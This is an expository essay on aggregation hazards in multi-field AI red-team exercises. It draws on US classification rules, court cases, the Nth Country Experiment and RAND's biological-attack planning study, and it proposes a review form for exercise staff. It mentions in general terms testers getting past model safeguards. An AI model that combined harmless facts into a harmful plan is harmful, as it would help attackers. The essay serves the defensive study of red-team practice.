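# The mosaic effect and aggregation hazards in joint AI red-team exercises

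## What the mosaic effect is and how it arises in a joint exercise

The mosaic effect occurs when items that reveal little separately reveal something significant when combined. Governments have long cited it as a reason to keep seemingly trivial facts secret. It also arises in a joint exercise, in which specialists from two or more risk fields, such as biology, cybersecurity and finance, work on one scenario to find out what an AI system could help an attacker do. Even if each specialist contributes only harmless facts, the group may leave with a dangerous plan that none of them had before.

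In a fictional case, a developer brings together a biologist, a cybersecurity specialist and a financial-crime specialist to work with a new AI model and asks what the model could do for a small group of attackers. Each specialist mentions a fact basic enough to tell first-year students. The biologist says that process P cannot start without supply S (item B). The cybersecurity specialist says that firms of a certain size take orders through system Y, which releases goods the same day (item C). The financial-crime specialist says that banks check payments of type Z once a week (item F).

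Then somebody asks who sells S, and the biologist answers that it is mostly firms of that size. Call this item L. It is the least technical remark of the morning, but it turns three unrelated pieces of trivia into the outline of a way to get S and be gone before anyone reviews the payment. All four items are necessary. Without B nobody has a reason to want S, without C or F there is no gap to use, and without L nothing connects the gap to S. A hazardous combination is a set of items like this one, which is dangerous together but not if any one item is missing. The biologist knew B and L before the meeting but had never heard of Y or Z.

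### Compilation, association and aggregation hazard

Suppose the staff write all four items on a whiteboard. The whiteboard is now a compilation, which is a collection of existing items in one body of information. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), then a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, described two kinds of compilation. A clerk can make a township map from public land records, or a table of distances between cities, and the result contains nothing that the records did not. A technical handbook or a review article does contain new information, because an expert judged what to include and what to leave out. The whiteboard looks much more like the review article, because each specialist picked one fact from a whole career that seemed to bear on the scenario.

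Item L is an association, a link between items that itself reveals something sensitive. Quist treats association separately from compilation, and he quotes a 1959 bulletin of the US Atomic Energy Commission that shows why. According to the bulletin, some technical data are properly unclassified until a reader can relate them to a particular programme. The bulletin also describes shipping records that each cover a trivial quantity but together disclose a significant total. To learn that total, a reader needs only enough records, not a link between them and something else. A joint exercise can reveal sensitive information in either way, though the fictional one did so through a link.

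An aggregation hazard is the risk that combining individually harmless items produces information that could help someone cause serious harm. The term is narrower than "mosaic effect", which also covers combinations that are usually harmless, such as a biographer's reconstruction of a journey from hotel bills.

### Where combined information fits among information hazards

An aggregation hazard is one kind of information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's typology ranges from film spoilers to financial markets, but a few of its categories are relevant to a joint exercise.

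A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find the promising ones, so anyone who singles out a few has done part of the attacker's search. Bostrom adds that the better defenders manage to focus on their own greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A successful red team focuses in this way. B, C, F and L were all public, but the exercise created an attention hazard by picking them out from thousands of other public facts.

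His "knowing-too-much hazard" concerns the participants, since having certain information can make a person a target. A payments expert may leave the exercise knowing something that a criminal would pay or threaten them to reveal.

Bostrom's typology has no separate entry for combined information. The nearest is "ideological hazard", in which ideas interact to produce a harmful outcome, but he reserves it for cases where information misleads someone by mixing with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. He excludes the idea of a nuclear bomb, which is dangerous only when combined with a good deal of true physics and engineering. Aggregation seems best understood as a way that data, idea and attention hazards arise, and a reviewer who checks items one at a time against his list would miss it. Bostrom does not treat hazards as a general case for secrecy. He writes that in many situations the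 best response is no response, because the benefits of information outweigh the risks and ignorance has its own dangers.

### The idea in US secrecy law

American judges were reasoning this way before they used the word "mosaic". In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit enforced the secrecy agreement that a former CIA officer had signed on joining the agency. He was planning a book about his work, and the ruling meant that he had to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. Chief Judge Haynsworth wrote that judges should not second-guess individual secrecy decisions because the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, so that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view.

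The passage is narrower than later quotations tend to suggest. It concerned items that were already classified, and the Fourth Circuit also held that the First Amendment bars such restraints on information that is unclassified or officially disclosed. So *Marchetti* explains why a secret that looks trivial may deserve to stay secret, but it does not hold that harmless public facts become secret when combined. One of the three judges, Craven, also disagreed that courts may never review a classification. He would have presumed that the government had acted reasonably and let a challenger try to prove otherwise.

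The mosaic metaphor appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the government to admit or deny this, and argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about methods. The court called this argument naive. It reasoned that a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the agency had acquired with those whose messages it had not. The foreign government could then get valuable information about which circuits the agency monitored, and the denials would be as useful as the confirmations. The judges compared intelligence work to the construction of a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information",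 and quoted *Marchetti* in support.

These opinions show that the inference is coherent but not how often anyone carries it out, because the D.C. Circuit asked only whether there was a reasonable danger of exposure and gave the executive's claim the "utmost deference". The Just Security essay *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* reports that the government increasingly relied on the argument after September 2001 to resist requests for records. In one case, the government persuaded a court to let it withhold information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks. Because the argument can justify withholding almost any fact, a red team needs to set limits on it before using it.

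Two separate doctrines share the name. The "mosaic theory" of securities analysis holds that an analyst may lawfully build a view of a company from public and minor non-public facts. The mosaic theory of Fourth Amendment law holds that prolonged collection of data about a person can amount to a search.

### Why AI testers work field by field, and why some would join up

A red team plays the attacker so that defenders can find weaknesses before a real attacker does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". In practice, outside experts question a model, try to get past its safeguards and record what they find.

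OpenAI's paper, which describes practice as of late 2024, lists natural sciences, cybersecurity, medicine and law as separate areas of testing, each with its own questions. This makes sense because only someone who knows a field can tell a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that judgement to require more knowledge as models improve. One area, "dangerous planning", cuts across the others and covers attack planning, obtaining illegal materials and getting around safeguards. But it is also listed separately, and the paper does not describe specialists from several fields working through one scenario together.

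The best argument for joint exercises comes from a narrower debate about whether AI and cybersecurity red teams should merge. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should. It draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, which found that the two communities work mostly independently. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that cyber teams do routinely. Real attackers ignore this boundary and take whichever route is easiest. The paper adds that a system can be vulnerable even when each component is safe on its own, because the components interact.

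This is a position paper, and its evidence comes from published articles, which may not reflect what teams do. Opponents reply that AI and ordinary software differ in kind and deserve separate institutions. Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult chemists or virologists when weapon development is in scope, but they do not propose an exercise that spans biology, finance and cybersecurity. Extending their argument that far is an inference, though it seems reasonable, since an attacker who needs a supply, a computer system and a payment has no reason to respect the boundaries between three professions. This inference also implies that the same interactions that make a joint exercise worth holding create the aggregation hazard.

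### Where information gathers, stage by stage

Ahmad and colleagues give four key steps for a red-teaming campaign: choose the participants, choose which version of the model they may use, provide interfaces and instructions, then synthesise the results and build evaluations. The steps do not cover what participants tell one another, which matters a great deal in a joint exercise. Dividing the exercise into design, briefing, play, debrief and report makes it easier to see what they tell one another. This division is a working scheme and does not come from documented AI practice.

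The control group is the staff who run the exercise, pass information between groups of participants and can stop the exercise. They write the scenario during design, and to write a good one they have to guess which facts from which fields might fit together. The planning file can therefore contain a hazardous combination before any specialist arrives.

OpenAI's red-team instructions may describe a model's known capabilities, its existing safeguards and the risk areas that matter most. This is good practice when an exercise covers a single field, but in a joint exercise every specialist learns from the common briefing which parts of the other fields deserve attention.

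Item L slipped out during play, when participants talk to each other. Information also accumulates in shared notes and in the conversation with the AI model. If three specialists type into one session, the model can draw on all their items, and its output may include the association that none of them had noticed. OpenAI asks each red teamer to record prompts and answers, the field concerned, a level of risk and the reasons for choosing that level. Those reasons are often the sensitive part, because a red teamer can't fully explain why an answer is dangerous without describing what it connects to.

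The debrief is designed to pool information. Participants explain what they tried and what the others' remarks made them think of, and in half an hour of friendly conversation they can complete a plan that existed in fragments during play.

The report then preserves the result and makes it easy to share. The result can also spread when developers reuse red-team material. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as seeds for automated tests and had GPT-4 generate similar ones. A dangerous combination that entered such a test set could remain there after the exercise ended and reach engineers who never attended it.

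### The plan, the output and the finding

By the end of the day, the fictional team may have produced three things that need protection, and a measure that protects one can leave the others exposed.

The people assembled the plan by putting B, C, F and L in the right relation. The staff can lock away the notes that contain it, but not people's memories of it. The AI model may have contributed nothing to it.

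Suppose the team asked the model how long the gap between shipment and review would last, and its output gave a correct figure. The figure is one more harmless item on its own, but combined with the plan it may turn an outline into a schedule. Deleting the log removes one copy, but anyone else with access to the same model could ask the same question, so lasting protection requires changing the model or its safeguards.

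The finding is the conclusion that the model can help with this kind of task. It can be stated in one sentence without any detail, so it is easy to mistake for the safe part. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in replicating it. Ahmad and colleagues similarly warn that exposing a little-known method of getting around a model's safeguards can speed up misuse. Yet the developer needs the finding more than anything else the exercise produces, because without it nobody will repair the model. Silence does not fully protect the finding either. If a developer publishes reassuring results for nine scenarios and says nothing about a tenth, a reader can draw the same sort of inference that the judges in *Halkin* drew from a list of confirmations and denials.

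## Deciding whether a combination is more dangerous than its parts

Once the four facts are on the whiteboard, somebody has to decide whether they are sensitive in combination. No AI developer appears to have published a rule for this decision. US officials have argued about a very similar one since at least the 1950s, because they often handle documents in which no single line is secret. They wrote their rules for state secrets, so anyone who applies them to a red team has to check where they don't fit.

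### The rule for compilations in US classification

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out how US officials classify national security information, which means marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and limiting who may see it. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

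So a collection of documents isn't secret merely because it is large. The whiteboard meets the condition about individual items, since none of the four facts alone reveals a way to get supply S and disappear before anyone reviews the payment. An alphabetical list of forty textbooks on process P doesn't meet that condition, because it relates the books only by alphabetical order.

The ordinary standards for classification are harder for a private exercise to meet. The information must belong to the US government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A developer that runs an exercise with its own staff and money will usually fail the first condition, so section 1.7(e)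 doesn't bind it, though it can still follow the rule voluntarily. But government contractors that produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

A president can replace an executive order at any time, but this one was still in force in August 2026. On 3 August, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the US government, issued a notice under the order that set out which agencies may exempt certain records from automatic declassification after 25 years (ISOO, 2026). Later that month, the office's director wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules for classification.

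### Nuclear information that is classified from its creation

Nuclear-weapon design falls under a separate and stricter rule. Information becomes classified under the executive order when an official decides to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it. Such information is usually called "born classified". Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls nuclear-weapons information the most notable exception to a system that otherwise rests almost entirely on executive orders. Quist points out that Restricted Data has no explicit requirement of government ownership or control, although he thinks it generally futile to classify information whose spread the government can't control.

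This changes the order of work in an exercise. A biologist and a cybersecurity specialist can combine their facts first and let the staff review the result. But if a physicist's public facts combine into weapon-design information, the combination may be legally restricted as soon as someone writes it on the whiteboard, so staff who plan a nuclear scenario need legal advice beforehand. The Act does not cover biology, ordinary software or payments.

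### Quist's case against classifying compilations

In 1991 Quist proposed a strict rule that officials should leave a compilation unclassified if every component, including the context, is unclassified and the compiler has added no substantive information.

Quist derives this from what classifiers sometimes call the "keystone" principle, which the US Department of Energy applied to nuclear information. Under this principle, nobody may divide classified information so that every part is unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting up a secret photograph like a jigsaw puzzle. At least one piece has to stay secret, or anyone could put the picture back together. So if no piece is secret, the picture can't be secret either. When a compilation does seem to reveal a secret, Quist concludes that somebody made a mistake earlier and should now classify the piece that gives the secret away. He argues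 that classifying only the assembled picture would be pointless, since an adversary can collect the same pieces. It would also cost money and teach staff to take secrecy labels less seriously.

Quist supports this with arithmetic. If releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, releasing an unclassified item does zero, by definition. The total damage from releasing any number of unclassified items is therefore also zero.

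The sum is correct only if damages add and never interact. A fuller version for the whiteboard would be

D(B, C, F, L) = d(B) + d(C) + d(F) + d(L) + I

where D is the damage from releasing all four items, each d is the damage from one item alone, and I is whatever extra damage comes from having them together. All four d terms are zero. The whole harm is in I, which Quist's sum leaves out.

Elsewhere he replies that a classifier should always assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. If B, C and F are already public, L does not score zero, because releasing it completes the plan. This preserves the keystone principle, but an item's score now depends on the order of release and on what else is public. Had L come out first and C last, C would have been the dangerous item. Nobody can therefore give an item a fixed score of zero and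 then add up the scores.

The reply also works only if a government still controls one of the pieces and a reviewer can see the inference. Exercise staff control none of the pieces and can't make public information about who sells S secret again. Quist's ideal reader is an expert in one "particular field of technology", but a reviewer with perfect knowledge of biology would still pass L as trivial, because the danger comes from an ordering system and a payment schedule that biologists never think about. The keystone principle is harder to apply when a combination crosses more fields, and a joint exercise deliberately crosses several.

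Quist concedes one further weakness in a footnote. If officials weigh risks against benefits, the risks of several items may add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose ten findings each carry a risk of 1 and each would teach defenders the same lesson, worth 5. Each finding seems worth publishing on its own, but all ten together carry a risk of 10 for a benefit of only 5.

### The Defense Department's view

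The US Defense Department disagreed with the strict rule. Its 1982 regulation, which Quist quotes, held that officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, but that they might have to "in unusual circumstances" if the combination provided "an added factor". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had similar guidance with better examples. The fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose may be classified, and so may the fact that it represents an official evaluation. Both examples apply to red teams, because a list that experts have declared complete is more useful to an attacker than the same list without that assurance.

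Quist suspects that the department needed its theory because of how it marked documents. Its staff classified each paragraph separately, so they could easily miss a connection between paragraph 3 and paragraph 30, and then had to use the compilation theory to correct the error. The Department of Energy did not mark Restricted Data this way, partly because a paragraph's sensitivity depends on the paragraphs around it. Quist admits that his explanation is oversimplified, but it is still a useful warning for AI testers who rate a model's answers one at a time, because a harmful link between two low-risk exchanges could easily go unrecorded.

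In 1956 the department also drew criticism from a committee it had set up, whose members were a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers. The committee described classifying such compilations as an attempt "to do the impossible", because the information was already public.

For a joint exercise, the department's position looks stronger than Quist allowed. Nobody can foresee every inference across biology, software and banking when each fact is first published, so somebody has to be able to look at the combination later. But "an added factor" can mean almost anything. Section 1.7(e) is narrower because it requires the official to find a relationship, which is fairly close to Quist's view that an association can be secret even when a mere compilation can't.

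### Four disputes over lists

Quist tests his rule on four cases under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request federal records. In each case, an agency refused a request for a list.

Two of the cases concern the same Pentagon publication, the Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed research reports, including some secret reports with unclassified titles. The Department of Defense issued these indexes openly for several years, then began to classify them because the titles together seemed to reveal where defence research was heading. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a federal district court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. Since all the titles were unclassified, the department gave up and released the whole document. The court did not decide whether the department had classified the compilation properly, so the case supports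 Quist's rule only in its practical result. Quist would address the department's worry by classifying the particular titles that reveal the trend.

*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned the same bulletins. This time the appeals court accepted the compilation theory, but called it classification in context, which Quist regards as another name for association. It also set aside the lower court's ruling for the department and asked for more facts, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue that public libraries held. That is probably the most useful question in any of the four cases, because somebody can go to a library and check. The lower court eventually refused the request, even though the department had by then replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted the contested information.

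*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) is a difficult case for Quist's distinction between clerks and experts. The requester wanted the numbers and titles of policy memoranda issued since January 1969, but later asked only for the unclassified titles. The council argued that a full list would help a foreign analyst see which issues worried the US government and how it reacted to world events. The court agreed, but it left the requester free to ask for any existing document that listed the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist treats the list as a compilation with substantive value added, because it gave the dates. But a clerk can sort titles by date, and Quist treats alphabetical order as a matter of form. A better explanation is that the sequence related the memoranda to world events. That relationship would be sensitive whether a clerk or an expert compiled the list, so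 a compilation can gain content without expert judgement.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the Army's resource ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The district court ordered the Army to release them all, remarking that different people could obtain the full set anyway by asking for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused. The appeals court sided with the Army, relying largely on statements from generals, and accepted that the full set had an "added factor". Quist is unconvinced, because a reader would deduce the supposed factor, the Army's combat potential, from the ratings themselves, so nobody had added anything. Immediately after its first refusal, the Army changed the regulation to make each unit's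 ratings Confidential. Quist recommends the same remedy, and the change suggests that the Army doubted whether it could protect the total while releasing the parts.

### How many items make a secret

If one Army unit's ratings are harmless and 168 units' ratings are not, the question is how many it takes to make a compilation harmful. Quist tries to answer this by extending his damage scale to information that is already classified. A Confidential item scores 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. On this scale, a hundred different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, so a compilation of them should be Secret. The items have to be different, because a hundred access codes to one computer do little more damage than a single code.

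Quist considers this rule sound in theory but recommends against it in practice, because people read more than one document. Suppose one Confidential report contains 60 items and another contains 50, both well below the threshold of 100. An employee cleared only for Confidential material reads both, as the job requires, and now holds 110 items, which together amount to a secret the employee has no right to know. The security office would have to raise the employee's clearance or punish whoever handed over the second report, although nobody did anything unusual. The office would also have to account for overlap, since if the reports had eleven items in common, the employee would hold only 99 and there would be no violation. To enforce the rule, it would need a register of every item each employee has ever read.

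Quist takes a harder puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. Suppose the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Should a list of 23 locations be classified, or one of 498 or 499? Adding up a score for each location doesn't answer this. If each location scores zero, the full list also scores zero. For the full list to score 100, each location must score 0.2, which means that even a single location isn't quite harmless.

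The Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 bulletin offered a practical remedy for totals of this kind, which was to protect enough of the individual records that nobody could collect a significant number from the rest. If any k of n items together make a secret, at most k − 1 can be open, so the agency must protect the other n − k + 1. For example, if any 23 of 500 silo locations make a secret, the agency must hide 478. If only the complete list is secret, it can hide just one, but an adversary who has the other 499 loses little by not having the last. The remedy works once somebody has chosen k, but that choice is a policy decision on which careful people could reasonably disagree.

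The whiteboard doesn't have this problem because its danger comes from a link between items, so the staff don't need to count them. Quantity matters when an exercise collects many similar items, such as a long series of small corrections that a model makes to one procedure. In that case, the staff should set a limit on the number of items before they begin and acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary.

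### Why an expert plan can be sensitive on Quist's own rule

Quist's strict rule against classifying compilations of public facts covers only those to which the compiler added nothing, so a plan made from public facts can still need protection. When a compiler uses expert judgement to select or assess the contents, Quist applies the ordinary principles of classification. Under these principles, officials should classify the result if the added information is secret in itself, or if its association with the older information makes either one secret.

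The fictional plan contains much that no public source contained. The specialists selected the facts, connected them through L and put them in a working order. Their agreement that the plan would succeed also adds information, because an outsider with the same four facts would not know whether some fifth fact spoils it. Without these additions, only four pieces of trivia remain. Since the harm comes from what the specialists added, Quist's principles allow the staff to treat the plan as sensitive without relying on the compilation theory.

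Quist finds a parallel in trade secret law. An appeals court held in 1965 that a company can own a secret made up entirely of publicly known components if their unique combination gives it a competitive advantage. A mere series of common workshop practices does not qualify.

An expert compilation is more dangerous than its parts only if the information it adds is harmful. Quist's example of an expert compilation is the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, which any library can buy.

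A compilation can also be dangerous even if making it takes no expertise. Quist considers an exception for compilations that need no skill but a very large amount of work, and mentions that the Manhattan Project used 15 person-years as a guideline for substantial effort. He rejects the exception because, in his view, labour alone adds no information. But the adversary in his argument is a foreign state, which can hire clerks to do the work. A small group of attackers can't spend 15 person-years gathering facts, so an AI model that gathers them could help the group greatly without contributing any insight. Exercise staff should probably disagree with him on this point and record the labour a model saves as well as the expertise it adds.

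### Claims that nobody can disprove

Any rule that allows information to be kept secret because of what it could reveal in combination also gives officials an argument that is hard to refute. The legal scholar David Pozen has objected that mosaic claims can be unfalsifiable and overbroad. An official who withholds a seemingly harmless record can always suppose that some adversary holds the missing piece, and an outsider cannot show that no such adversary exists. If no harm follows, the official can credit the secrecy. Because any fact might combine with another, the same reasoning would justify withholding any record, however harmless.

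Judges have still accepted many such claims, and the Department of Justice summarises their reasons in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act. Any prediction of harm is speculative to some extent, so judges would overstep their role if they demanded proof of actual harm. They ask whether the agency's judgement is reasonable, specific, plausible and in good faith, and they recognise that the agency knows more about intelligence than they do. In 2017, for example, a district court let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, because together they could reveal national security information that was not evident from any one document alone. Judges sometimes reject these claims. In 2018 the same court found that the government had properly classified information about the health of military detainees, but not the detainees' reactions to being told they would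 be moved.

Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many requests for FBI records, tested this deference by asking the FBI for its records about the mosaic effect. In 1982 the bureau's director, William Webster, had described a test called "Operation Mosaic", which concerned how people could combine harmless-looking FBI releases with other releases, or with their own knowledge, to uncover sources and investigations. The FBI told Shapiro that one of its searches had found nothing relevant. But it had also sent him an internal worksheet from that search, which listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, so comparing the two documents revealed a discrepancy that neither showed alone.

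In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found the FBI's explanation inadequate. The FBI had not explained how it decided that some files on the worksheet were irrelevant, or how it knew that others no longer existed. For files whose numbers it had blacked out, it had not disclosed which of those two reasons applied. A search for "Operation Mosaic" had produced three more files, which the FBI dismissed as "counterintelligence and organized crime information", the two programmes where Webster had said the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The judges sent the case back for a fuller explanation without deciding whether mosaic reasoning is valid, so the ruling is evidence only about how much explanation an agency owes.

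The FBI had more success in court when it gave details. According to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020), a district court upheld a refusal after the bureau reviewed all the documents for a mosaic effect and described the pending investigations that disclosure might affect. Lawfare reported that in an earlier Shapiro case, Judge Randolph Moss let the FBI withhold worksheets like the one above only case by case, where a skilled requester could use them to build a mosaic.

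### A written test for exercise staff

Exercise staff can hold themselves to a similar standard by filling in a form before they restrict a combination. The working form here draws on the classification rules and the court cases, and is not documented AI practice.

1. What relationship does the combination reveal that no single item reveals?
2. Who could already assemble it?
3. What expertise did the participants or the model add?
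4. What harm would follow from disclosure?
5. What evidence would show that this claim is wrong?

Staff should be able to state the relationship required under section 1.7(e) in one sentence. If nobody can, they should treat the items as ordinary. Otherwise, a reviewer crosses out each item in turn and checks whether the relationship remains. Any item that can be removed without losing the relationship is not part of the hazardous combination and needs no restriction. The reviewer can also shuffle the items, as the *Halperin* court suggested for the titles. If the harm disappears when the items are in random order, staff need to protect the order but can let the items circulate.

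To find out who could already assemble the combination, the staff have to search for public sources that connect B, C, F and L. Finding the four items separately doesn't help, because everyone already knew they were public. A trade magazine that connects them would be strong evidence that others could assemble the combination. The staff should also specify what kind of person could do so, because a combination that any bank's fraud department could assemble may still be new to a small group of attackers.

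The expertise entry on the form should record who selected, connected, ordered and confirmed the items, with the model's share on a separate line. If the specialists did everything, the plan may be dangerous, but the developer has learned little about its model. The entry should also record any labour the model saved.

The description of harm follows the executive order's requirement that an official be able to identify or describe the damage. It has to state what someone could do with the combination that they could not do with the separate items. "Could help a bad actor" should not be accepted, because it would apply to any chemistry textbook.

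The request for contrary evidence is a response to Pozen's objection. If the staff can't think of any evidence that would change their minds, their claim isn't testable and they should not restrict anything because of it.

For the fictional whiteboard, the completed form might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| New relationship | A buyer can get the supply that process P needs up to a week before any bank reviews the payment. |
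| Who could assemble it | Someone who knows both the trade in S and the review of payments. A search found no public source that connects the two. |
| Expertise added | The biologist chose B and supplied L, and the other specialists supplied C and F. The group ordered the items and agreed that the plan would work. The model added nothing. |
| Harm | An attacker could start P before anyone had a reason to investigate the purchase. |
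| Contrary evidence | A published account of the same gap, or proof that banks now check payments of type Z every day. |

The alphabetical list of textbooks would fail at the first question.

Staff will sometimes be unsure whether a combination is more dangerous than its parts. Under Obama's order, officials who have significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. That default protects the public against excessive secrecy, but copying it is risky when a team first suspects it has found a route to mass harm. The 30-day rule for contractors suggests a compromise. Staff can protect the combination at once and give a reviewer a fixed time to decide. The restriction then lapses unless the reviewer has confirmed it.

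The order also requires classifiers to identify themselves, give a concise reason and set a date or event for declassification. People who hold the information may challenge the decision before an impartial official or panel, and agencies may not retaliate against them. Nobody may classify information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. AI developers especially need this rule about errors and embarrassment, because a finding that a developer's model helps attackers is both hazardous and embarrassing. Challenges should be heard by someone other than the person who wants to launch the model.

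End dates on labels matter because people copy labels into later documents. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, US officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carried an existing classification into a new document. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so a mistaken label on a whiteboard could reappear in many later files.

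The completed form is a hazard because the answer to its first question states the plan in one sentence. The order lets officials omit details from a classification marking if those details would reveal more classified information. Exercise staff can similarly store the full form with the plan and circulate only the decision, the reviewer's name and the date the restriction ends.

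## Estimating whether a mixed group could assemble a dangerous plan

The organiser has to decide how tightly to run the day long before the four facts are on the whiteboard and exercise staff can fill in a form about it. That decision depends on how likely the specialists are to assemble a dangerous plan. An organiser who overestimates the danger will separate people who could safely have worked together, while one who underestimates it will learn only at the debrief that the group could assemble such a plan.

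Nobody appears to have measured how likely a group of people from biology, cybersecurity and finance is to assemble a dangerous plan. The closest evidence comes from a nuclear weapons laboratory in the 1960s, a 2024 biosecurity study, about forty years of psychology experiments and a few recent trials with novices.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts used the phrase "Nth country" for whichever state would be next to acquire nuclear weapons. From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out whether such a state could design one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons, could produce a credible design from unclassified technology alone.

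According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the laboratory chose two physicists for the experiment, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers expected the work to take one year, but it took three.

The participants could use any open literature, as well as unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. The managers feared that in conversation the participants would learn from an expert's raised eyebrow which of their ideas were right.

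The laboratory also treated the participants' own thinking as secret. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, explains that Dobson and Selden received clearances for weapons-design information because anything they worked out would be "born classified", even though they kept away from other people's classified ideas. Afterwards, the laboratory treated only two facts as unclassified: that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded. When the Energy Department released the main report, it withheld even the list of public books and articles they had read, from which a reader could have learned which sources mattered.

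Accounts differ on whether they succeeded. The State Department called the design workable in an announcement at the time. Dobson recalled that a senior colleague, James Frank, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. But two laboratory scientists, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, were sceptical in the surviving part of their critique in the original report. The laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the participants' figures, and Eby and Germain thought confidence in the expected result was unwarranted.

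The historian Alex Wellerstein relies on that critique in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), where he argues that the released pages contain no evidence of success, and that people who cite the experiment to show that nuclear weapons are easy to design may be misleading their readers. He has what he calls a hunch that three physicists lacked the necessary range of skills, and that a team with more experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better. If he is right, there is reason to worry more about mixed groups than about groups from one field.

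The experiment can't show whether a mixed group could assemble a dangerous plan, because all the participants were physicists. They combined public facts from a literature they already knew how to read, and nobody ran a second team with an engineer and a chemist. Frank placed the participants in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three such physicists could have done it.

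The wartime designers at Los Alamos had not been sure that a bomb was possible, whereas Dobson and his colleagues knew that it was and that the laboratory wanted a design. Participants in a joint exercise would have a similar advantage, because asking specialists to find a route to harm suggests that there is one.

### RAND's planning cells

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, is much closer to a joint exercise. It tested whether the language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve cells, each with three researchers, played malicious groups. RAND suggested that each cell include a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member,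 to write an operational plan.

For each of four fictional scenarios, RAND randomly gave one cell the internet alone, one the internet and model A, and one the internet and model B. Three more cells had different skills. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. RAND added the third after seeing other cells struggle to get useful help from the models. Its members were very good at getting past models' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations.

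Eight experts scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately at first. Then they met, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored again. RAND combined the two averages into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

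This is a geometric mean, so a plan with unbalanced scores rates lower than a balanced plan with the same ordinary average. A plan that scores 3 for both has a viability of 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 has only 2.2. That suits a hazardous combination, where strength in one field can't replace a missing item from another.

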